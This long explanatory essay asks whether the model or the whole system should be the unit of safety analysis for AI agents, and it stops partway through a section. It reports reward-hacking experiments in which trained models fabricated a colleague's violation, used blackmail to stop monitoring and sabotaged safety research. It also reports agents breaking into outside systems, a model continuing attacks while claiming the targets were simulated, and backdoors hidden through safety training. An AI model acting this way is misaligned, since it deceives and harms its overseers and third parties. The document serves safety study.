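# Do autonomous AI agents make the model a better or worse unit of safety analysis?

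## What an AI agent consists of, and what a unit of analysis is for

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out instructions in the model's output, such as to run a command, open a web page or send a message. The model itself is a trained network that turns input text into output text using a fixed set of numbers called its weights. The software around it, called the scaffold or often the harness, executes the instructions, returns the results to the model as new text, and repeats this until the task ends.

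The unit of analysis is what researchers examine when an agent causes harm or might do so. It can be the model alone, the model together with its scaffold and surroundings, or a whole group of agents that work together. Researchers disagree about which to choose.

### One small job, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traced a single request through Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming agent that runs on the user's computer. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The scaffold sends the model a much longer text, the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a message about permissions, any standing instructions from the user, a short note giving the current folder and the type of command line, and finally the request.

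A tool is an operation that the model can request by name. Codex's tools include ones for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), updating a plan, and searching the web, as well as any external tools the user has connected, such as a weather service.

After reading the prompt, the model decides what to do next by producing either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, it writes some reasoning and then requests a command that prints the current README. So far, the model has only produced text. The scaffold acts by running the command and appending the result to the prompt. The model observes the result simply by taking in the longer prompt, and can then request an edit. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one turn, which ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool. The main product by then,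 as Bolin points out, is often the code that the agent has changed on the machine, so reading the closing message, which only announces the changes, is not enough to check the work.

Permissions are what the agent's accounts, credentials and network access technically allow it to do. Codex includes a message in the prompt describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user first. It also runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, which confines them even if the model doesn't follow the message. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. Two people can therefore run the same model in the same scaffold with very different permissions.

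The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold resends the conversation each time. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long. Some agents also store notes and read them back in later sessions. Stored text of this kind, beyond what fits in the current input, is the agent's memory. Memory is different from lasting authority, because an agent can lose all record of a conversation and still hold the password it received there.

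The remaining part is the environment, meaning everything the agent can observe and change. For the README job, that is a project folder on one machine. For other agents, it includes live websites, bank accounts or laboratory instruments.

### The configured system

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents up to the end of August 2026, put these parts into a formula:

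S = (M, H, E, U)

S is the configured system. M is the model, H the harness or scaffold, E the environment, and U the user or institution that sets the agent's goal and delegates authority to it. H is the broadest of the four and includes prompts, memory, tool descriptions, retries, checks on results, credential handling and the buttons a person uses to approve actions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a multi-turn safety test for agents, uses almost the same scheme but has only M, H and E.

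Including U is useful because an agent may be technically able to do something it isn't authorised to do. Zhu and Cai give the example of the instruction "handle my travel", which sets no spending ceiling and doesn't say whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. An agent with the user's card details could buy one. A description of the software would show that the purchase was possible, but whether it was authorised depends on U.

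Zhu and Cai deliberately keep the people an agent affects out of U. An agent that cancels a booking or rewrites a shared document affects people who gave it no instructions and may be unable to stop it. An analyst who counted them as part of the "user" would be treating one person's consent as everyone's. Zhu and Cai argue that these people need notice, a way to contest what the agent did, and a remedy, all separate from the user's controls. Otherwise a task can count as a success because the user is satisfied, even if it harmed someone else.

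The formula also helps separate several developments that the word "autonomy" tends to conflate. Zhu and Cai observe that when people call a system "more agentic", they may mean a stronger model, a richer scaffold, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and that each of these can occur without the others. For example, a weak model can hold broad credentials, while a very capable one may have no authority to act. So a claim that growing autonomy shifts risk towards or away from the model is incomplete unless it specifies which of these has grown.

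### Explaining, predicting, intervening

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder that another team still needs.

The deletion has several possible explanations. The model may tend to guess when it should ask. The scaffold may have dropped the sentence that marked the folder as shared when it shortened a long history. Or the deletion may have required both, so that either a more careful model or a better summary would have prevented it. This last case is an interaction effect, an outcome that neither factor would have produced alone, so there is no good answer to which of the two "really" caused it.

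Prediction can call for a different unit. A second company that plans to put the same model into its own scaffold needs to know which behaviours will carry over with the model. If the first company changes nothing, it can count how often its own set-up goes wrong, and for that purpose it hardly matters which component causes the failures.

The questions of what caused the accident, what to change and whom to hold responsible can have different answers. The company can withdraw the agent's permission to delete folders today, even if the underlying cause was a tendency of the model that only the developer could train away. Responsibility may lie elsewhere, since a court can order a developer or an employer to pay damages but cannot order a model to. One can consistently hold that the model's tendency explains the accident, that the permissions were the thing to fix, and that the employer owes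 the other team an apology. Some of the disagreement over units of analysis arises because people are answering different questions.

### Dispositions and measured propensities

The argument for studying the model depends on the model having dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object has a disposition if it would show a certain behaviour under a certain trigger. For example, a glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if it never breaks.

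Two well-known difficulties for that account carry over to agents. First, the glass would survive the blow if it were wrapped in packing material, yet most people would still call it fragile, because the packing prevents the breakage without changing the glass. Similarly, a scaffold that blocks every delete command stops a model that deletes too readily from doing damage, but doesn't change the model. Second, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a bystander who hates styrofoam heard the blow and tore the dish apart. The cause would lie outside the dish, just as it lies outside the model when an agent wipes the wrong folder because its scaffold supplied the wrong location.

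Some philosophers reject the usual reading of the glass, arguing that once wrapped, it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. David Lewis held that dispositions depend only on what the thing itself is like, although the encyclopedia notes that this is hard to reconcile with his own treatment of the wrapped glass. The dispute over agents is similar. "Deletes files when it has broad permissions" can be read as a fact about the model or about the model plus its permissions, and much of the confusion goes away once the speaker states the full trigger.

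A propensity is the measured counterpart, the rate at which a model shows some behaviour under stated conditions. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the word for the underlying tendency instead. A propensity differs from a capability, which is what the model can do if it tries. A single rate is easy to misread because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, it depends on the mix of situations in the test. For example, a model might delete without asking whenever its instructions are ambiguous, and never otherwise. The same model would then have a rate of 5% on a test where 5 of 100 tasks are ambiguous, and 60% on a test where 60 are.

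Their remedy is to estimate the tendency itself, as a position θ on a scale, for instance from reckless to over-cautious. Each test item gets a band of acceptable positions, from b₁ to b₂, and the model's chance of success on that item is proportional to

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply the chance falls off at the edges of the band. A model can fail by having too little of the tendency or too much. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks that the researchers had held back, which is some evidence that a stable trait is there to measure. The tests were multiple-choice questions on matters such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, though, and that is a long way from an agent at work on live files.

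*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model's outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the disposition behind them. It cites experiments from 2024 in which models with a planted trigger kept the triggered behaviour through later safety training. In some cases, training taught a model to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. So even when careful testing measures a rate of zero, the model may still have a disposition whose trigger no tester supplied.

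Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, add that many tests don't involve an agent. A tester describes a scenario in a paragraph and asks the bare model what it would do. An agent in that scenario would have to work out what was going on from a jumble of emails, chat messages and files, and then act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the model's answers are unlikely to represent how an agent would behave, but they concede that this is still an open empirical question.

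### Why agents reopened the question

The dispute predates AI agents. Selbst, boyd and colleagues coined the term "framing trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) for the mistake of drawing the boundary of analysis too tightly around the technical part of a system. A tool that scores defendants' risk before trial may be guaranteed fair, but the guarantee can fail if the judge follows only some of the scores, because the judge decides whom to release or detain. Analysis that counts people, organisations and rules as parts of the system is called sociotechnical. Donta, Saleh and colleagues apply it to agents in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026).

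In the courtroom, a judge can overrule the model's output before it affects the outcome. An agent may have nobody in that role, because the model's output is a command that the scaffold runs. Without a judge, the model's tendencies come closer to determining what happens. But a command can have effects only through the tools and permissions that people chose to grant, so those choices also matter more.

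People can still supervise an agent by approving its commands or reviewing its results, but the evidence indicates that they do so less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. On several plans, a classifier now screens commands by default. Experienced users seem to supervise the agent less closely, but they don't stop supervising it. An earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced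 users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

Review of finished code has also declined, though less uniformly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a firm that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so that figure gives no sign that the code got worse. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority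 of heavy users produces it. The review rate fell below 30% for people who operate fleets of agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but notes that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

Agents' outputs are actions, and people check a smaller share of them. Three positions on the right unit of analysis start from this fact. Some people, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, would analyse the system. They hold that the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations in it. Others would analyse the model. They argue that the same weights are used in a great many scaffolds, that the model's dispositions persist across them, and that these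 dispositions affect outcomes more as outside checks decrease. Still others would analyse groups of agents. They argue that agents increasingly pass work, messages and mistakes to one another, so inspecting any single agent, however closely, will miss some failures.

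## The case for analysing the whole system

The slogan for this position comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in March 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The essay is mostly about people who misuse models on purpose, so it is less clear how much of its argument applies to an agent that does harm nobody asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written about agents directly, and safety engineers have made a more general argument that doesn't depend on misuse.

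### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that nobody can ask whether an output is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, and someone can ask a model to write the email without showing it that page.

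The model therefore can't distinguish the fraudulent request from the ordinary one. To stop it from helping with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also block marketing and other legitimate uses. Under any weaker rule, the model will refuse some innocent requests and still help with fraudulent ones. Better training doesn't solve this, because the user hasn't used a jailbreak, a trick that makes the model break its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as a separate and potentially fixable problem.

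They make the same argument about biological weapons, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times more than false ones did. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise real news stories for someone who added the misleading context later. They compare a model that can't be misused to "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

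Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers can now do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that found its model useful for hacking would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

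The claim is narrower than the title. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, reward hacking (getting the score for a task without doing it as intended) and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and they don't analyse these in full. They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which they think a model should refuse to produce. They first included intimate images made without consent in this exception, but withdrew them after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person consented. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model.

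The premise that the model lacks context is weaker for agents. An agent that writes the email and also builds the page it links to has the whole fraud in its input. When an agent deletes files without being asked, no adversary is hiding context from it. It may still lack context, such as whether another team needs the files, but it could often have checked or asked.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor write about agents

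Kapoor and Narayanan set out their broader framework in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it is a mistake to treat it as something like a separate species. Kapoor (2025), writing with others in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, concluded from this that safety can't rest on training alone and that AI should not run critical systems autonomously. In February 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

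Kapoor and Narayanan give their fullest treatment of the issue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many AI safety researchers saw the break-in as a failure of alignment, the effort to give models the intended goals and conduct, while security practitioners mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan find something right in both views but lean towards the second. They argue that known methods of AI control, meaning security measures that restrict and monitor agents, would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money is likely to do more good in control than in alignment. They do not think control is solved, because more capable agents will need better methods, usable tools and companies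 organised so that staff adopt them. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In response, they add the test environment and the company's habits to the analysis. Someone who prefers to analyse the model could draw the opposite lesson, since a model's tendencies matter more if companies can't be relied on to contain it.

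By November 2026 the argument had become one about how much weight to give each defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call alignment "only one part" of a broad portfolio of defences. They argue that the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so a plan that depended on every model being well behaved would fail as soon as one was not.

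### Safety as a property of control

Safety engineers reached a similar view decades before language models. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can arise from the way a system's parts interact, even when no part has failed. This makes safety an emergent property, one that is simple to describe for the whole system but awkward or impossible to describe for its parts. For example, inspecting one locomotive won't reveal whether two trains can meet on a single track, because that depends on the signals, the timetable and the crews together.

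*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI, drawing lessons from past disasters. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The MAX-8 version had important differences that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A developer who offers a model's test results as proof that it will be safe in a new scaffold is making the same kind of argument.

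Kroll and colleagues argue that a large model only looks like one component, because it contains a great many components, inputs and human decisions. This is their answer to anyone who might object that agents are different because so much of what an agent does happens inside a single part. They are right, but the same model goes into every scaffold that uses its weights, which is a reason to inspect it closely.

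Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), has an accompanying hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adopts both for AI because they treat an organisation and its technology as one control structure, and a safety problem as a loss of control somewhere within it.

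An STPA analyst begins by identifying losses, the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. The analyst then looks for hazards, the system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, and restates each hazard as a constraint that the system must never enter that state.

After that, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give instructions, to whom, and what feedback comes back. A controller may be a person, a program or a department. Each acts on its own picture of what it controls, which may be wrong or out of date. The analyst then works out when each instruction would create a hazard. These cases are called unsafe control actions, and the final step is to work out how each could happen.

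### An agent with write access to a database

An online shop gives an agent write access to its customer database and tells it to merge duplicate records. One loss would be the permanent destruction of customers' data. A hazard that leads to this loss is a live database with wrong changes that nobody can undo, so the constraint is that every change must stay reversible until someone has checked it. An engineer writes the merging rule and can revoke the agent's access. The agent sends changes to the database, which returns a success or failure message. Each morning the engineer receives a summary of the previous day's changes.

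STPA distinguishes four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe:

| How the instruction goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The agent merges the records of two different people |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The engineer leaves the agent's access in place after customers complain |
| It comes at the wrong time | The engineer revokes access after the last good backup has gone |
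| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent breaks off halfway, leaving orders attached to deleted customers |

The agent might merge the wrong records because its model tends to guess when two entries look alike, but the same loss can occur without that tendency. The engineer's rule treats entries with the same name and address as the same person, and a father and son share both. The agent applies the rule correctly and merges their records. At midnight the scheduled backup overwrites the previous copy, so the son's record is gone from the backup too by the time the engineer gets the scheduled summary at eight. Every component met its specification, and a test of how well the model follows instructions would have found nothing wrong.

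The shop can fix this by keeping each backup for longer than it takes someone to read the summary. The guessing would need its own fix, and STPA lists it separately.

A more elaborate fix would be to add a second agent to check the first. The sociologist Charles Perrow and researchers on high-reliability organisations, which keep accidents rare in dangerous work, agree that accidents emerge from complexity. They disagree about whether adding controls like this one helps or only makes the system more complex. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who holds that a new control can help if the analyst derives it from an explicit model of the system and keeps checking it against that model. Redesigning the system so that the hazard can't occur is better still, because it reduces both the risk and the complexity.

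### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's software. They reconstructed this generic company from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and it already has sandboxes, monitoring and human code review. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

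One of the eight hazards in their STPA is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe control action under this hazard is shutting down an agent instance too late. This can happen without anything breaking, because the warning may wait in a queue, or safety staff may see the problem at once but need several approvals before they can act. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay before review. That coverage is impressive, but an agent can change a lot of code during the delay.

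A second method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), examines whether a written plan assigns every task to someone. Applying it to the published safety frameworks, company reports and laws revealed about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. The documents name no one to carry out four types of action, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model. They name someone who can authorise wider deployment early, but no one with the matching power to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have undisclosed people in these roles.

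The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. It produced four patterns:

- Pressure to be productive loosens several safeguards at once. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code with the same hours.
- The company installs a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
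- The agent's code and tests gradually fill the codebase and become the standard by which people and tools judge its next piece of work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that capability evaluations, alignment benchmarks and propensity tests would have revealed none of this. They are right, since a slow approval process or an unfilled role isn't a fact about the model. But the results are still only candidates, because they come from public documents, a language model suggested some of the scenarios and patterns, and nobody has checked whether the patterns occur in a real company.

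The study also shows where a systems analysis needs information about the model. A company can't match its safeguards to a model's capabilities without measuring them. FRAM also assumes that everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption. To judge how likely that is, the company would have to study the model's dispositions as well as its own procedures.

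### Who delegates and who bears the consequences

Sociotechnical writers are also concerned with how agents get their authority. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the model should propose actions but never authorise them, because a small misreading can alter someone's permissions or start an irreversible process. A separate system would run low-risk actions automatically, show a person the evidence for medium-risk ones and ask them to confirm, and require independent verification for the rest. It would also record which rule allowed each action, so that an investigator could trace a bad decision back to the people who made the rule. The paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it gives reasons for this design but no evidence of how well it works.

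Asking a person to confirm an action helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise it may mainly shift the blame. Kroll and colleagues cite the automated Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the cyclist, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. People who aren't actively in control tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Someone who has approved several hundred harmless commands from an agent is in much the same position as that driver.

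Zhu and Cai's concern for people who gave an agent no instructions has an older parallel in health care. A widely used kind of model chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Kroll and colleagues note that its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that using costs as the measure would introduce it.

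Organisations can also weaken their safeguards without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a degraded condition as normal because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. A few engineers had warned against launching the shuttle in such cold weather, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. Users of Claude Code who switch off its permission prompts after a run of harmless commands may be at an early stage of the same process, although nobody has shown that they have more accidents.

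Kroll and colleagues think a warning counts only if the organisation has agreed in advance to act on it. Their best example is the error budget, which many engineers who run large websites use to limit how much downtime a service may have. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Managers can often overrule the delay, but they must then give everyone a written review of what happened. The budget works because managers accepted it before they had a product waiting to ship.

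### Where the system ends

Kroll and colleagues admit that the boundary of a system is often "fungible and resistant to firm definition". Critics can therefore object that an analyst could keep widening it from the agent to the scaffold, the manager and the market, until nobody in particular is responsible. A developer whose model deletes a customer's data could blame the permissions, and the customer who set the permissions could blame the developer's instructions. In the 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They suspected that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make accountability simple.

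Systems analysts reply that they have to set the boundary before they look for causes, and give their reasons for it. Carlucci and colleagues set theirs around the developer's organisation. They left harm to society for a separate analysis because a combined analysis would have been too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. They accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. The method is meant to make such choices visible so that others can dispute them.

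Every controller within the system boundary, including the agent, has duties. This kind of analysis makes it hard to excuse anyone, because it shows who should have acted and didn't, or that the company never assigned the job to anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise combine their view of safety with a demand that companies be held liable.

This answers the worry about excuses fairly well, but it doesn't show how much each component matters. STPA lists ways a loss could happen but doesn't identify which is most likely, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the ones they found because they had no operational data. If a model's tendencies caused most of the losses in practice, a careful analysis could still list them as one cause among dozens. Kroll and colleagues also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people mistake a system that has passed it for a safe one.

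## The case for analysing the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024). O'Keefe grants that they make important points, along with some incorrect ones, and makes the modest claim that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting where people use it. Choosing between these levels takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that exclude either one are unhelpful.

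The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the same essay that they didn't think aligning models was useless, only that safety had to be much broader. One reader who commented on the AI as Normal Technology essay complained that it conflates the claim that good model properties aren't enough to make a system safe with the claim that model properties can't pose a safety problem. The phishing example supports only the first claim. Another reader asked about a model that does something malicious its user didn't request. Anyone using such a model would want to know about that tendency beforehand, and it is hard to see where the tendency would be located if not in the model.

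This mixed view is sensible, but it gives no rule for choosing the level. O'Keefe's later work on agents supplies part of one.

### When the person in charge is the danger

O'Keefe co-wrote *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article which argues that in high-stakes settings, developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal (the person they act for) and break the law whenever that serves the principal. A henchman would often look law-abiding because it would avoid crimes that are easy to detect, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

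The user or institution that deploys an agent usually chooses its permissions, its approval steps and who reads its logs. A deployer who wants the agent to commit a crime therefore controls most of the safeguards inside the system. Outsiders can still investigate and prosecute, but before the crime is committed, the main remaining obstacle may be the model's refusal.

The article compares agents to companies. Courts can punish a company after it breaks the law, but the law also grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a company break the law breach their duties to it. These rules exist partly because the state can't easily monitor companies. The article argues that a general disposition to obey the law will matter for the same reason in agents that are powerful and hard to monitor. It presents this as a complement to holding developers and users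 liable.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, limit their firmest demand to agents that exercise the government's coercive powers, such as surveillance and prosecution. Liability is weakest there because immunity doctrines often protect governments and officials from lawsuits. They make no such demand for agents that serve private users, because police and civil courts can probably handle much of the enforcement. A society therefore needs less from the model when its other safeguards work well.

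They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to be sure an agent will follow the law as faithfully when unwatched as when watched, or how to rule out a secret phrase that switches off its restraint. A principal who can retrain the model may also be able to remove the restraint altogether.

### Why autonomy puts more weight on the model

Most agents don't work for criminals, but the same reasoning applies to them. As people review less of what an agent does, more of the model's bad choices take effect.

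General-purpose scaffolds strengthen the case for analysing the model, because they rule out few harmful actions, and which of the rest the agent takes depends on the model. An airline assistant whose scaffold only lets it look up flights, change seats and pass customers to a human can't do much harm, whatever its model's tendencies. Developers of a coding agent don't know in advance what jobs it will get, so they give it a shell, with which it can do nearly anything its account allows. A company can narrow the agent's permissions for a particular job, but it then loses some of the agent's flexibility.

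Safeguards also fail, as when someone connects a test machine to the internet by mistake or leaves an old password valid. Model analysts argue that a model should still behave acceptably when they do, much as a bank wants honest cashiers even though it has a vault. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites one such case from Anthropic's assessment of its own security tests, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

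### The arithmetic of many actions

Suppose that an agent has a chance p of doing something harmful each time it acts, and that every action is independent of the others. The chance of at least one harmful act in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance (p) of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 unreviewed actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company adds a check that stops nine harmful acts in ten, p falls to 0.01% and the chance of at least one falls to about 9.5%. These rates are illustrative.

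| Model's rate of harmful acts | Share the check stops | Chance of harm in 1,000 actions | Chance of harm in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 1% | 9.5% |

Differences in a model's tendencies that are too small to notice in a short test can decide whether a long deployment goes wrong, which is a reason to analyse the model. An ordinary check achieved the same improvement without touching the model, which is a reason to analyse the system. Both arguments are right, because p is the model's rate of harmful acts multiplied by the share that get past the check, and a tenfold cut in either has the same effect. The table also shows that greater autonomy can cancel this gain, since an agent that takes ten times as many actions is as likely to cause harm as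 it was before the cut.

The formula treats a blocked act as final, but an agent can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the check, an agent that makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection from the check therefore depends partly on whether the model tends to stop when blocked or look for a way round.

### One set of weights, many deployments

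The assumption that agents fail independently is weakest for copies of one model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single flaw disables several parts that were supposed to fail separately. If thousands of companies run agents on the same weights, a flaw in those weights is a common cause of failure for all those agents.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent that takes one action today, and each action has a 0.1% risk of causing harm. If the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one company is harmed, but rarely more than a few are. The same average risk could also come from one kind of message that always misleads the model and reaches every company at once, on one day in 1,000. The chance of any harm on a given day is then only 0.1%, but when harm occurs, it affects all 1,000 companies. The expected number of harmed companies is one in both cases,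 but the second is much harder to prepare for because no company is left unaffected to take over another's work.

A check is also weaker when it shares the errors of the model it checks. Suppose a company uses a second copy of the model to review the first copy's actions, and the reviewer stops nine in ten harmful acts on a test. If it misses the tenth because both copies misread the same kind of situation, it will miss harmful acts in that kind of situation every time. A reviewer with different weights, or a fixed rule such as a spending limit, may be a better safeguard even if it stops fewer harmful acts on the test.

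Shared weights also make flaws easier to fix widely. A developer that retrains the model can correct every deployment that adopts the new version, while a company that fixes its own scaffold corrects only its own deployments. The flaw may not show up equally in every deployment, though, because companies give the model different prompts, tools and permissions. In experiments that change only the scaffold, a model's safety scores can change too. The common-cause argument therefore needs evidence that some tendencies persist across deployments that share the same weights.

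### A tendency learned in one task and shown in another

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the main result in an open version of the experiment.

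Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at how to cheat, and training rewarded the model for passing the tests. They then tested the model on tasks unrelated to programming. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by fabricating a compliance violation by a human colleague. In another, it had material it could use to blackmail someone and stop the company from adopting a system that would monitor it. An automated auditor also probed it in a range of conversations.

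Misalignment on these tests rose as the model learned to cheat. It didn't rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs on a repaired version of the problems that made cheating impossible. Since all the models faced the same tests, the difference must come from how training changed the weights. This is good evidence that a model can have a disposition that carries over from one kind of task to another.

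In the same study, the disposition depended heavily on context. In some runs, the training prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models cheated just as much, but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The misalignment seems to have come less from the act of cheating than from what it implied about the kind of assistant the model was.

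Jose and Stastny also tried to provide the same protection in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. So a model's stated views may be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

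### Dispositions with narrow triggers

A developer who discovers such a tendency may try to train it away. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this training can stop the tendency from appearing in the usual tests while leaving it in place elsewhere. They note that MacDiarmid and colleagues had already seen such context-dependent misalignment in a model that had gone through later safety training.

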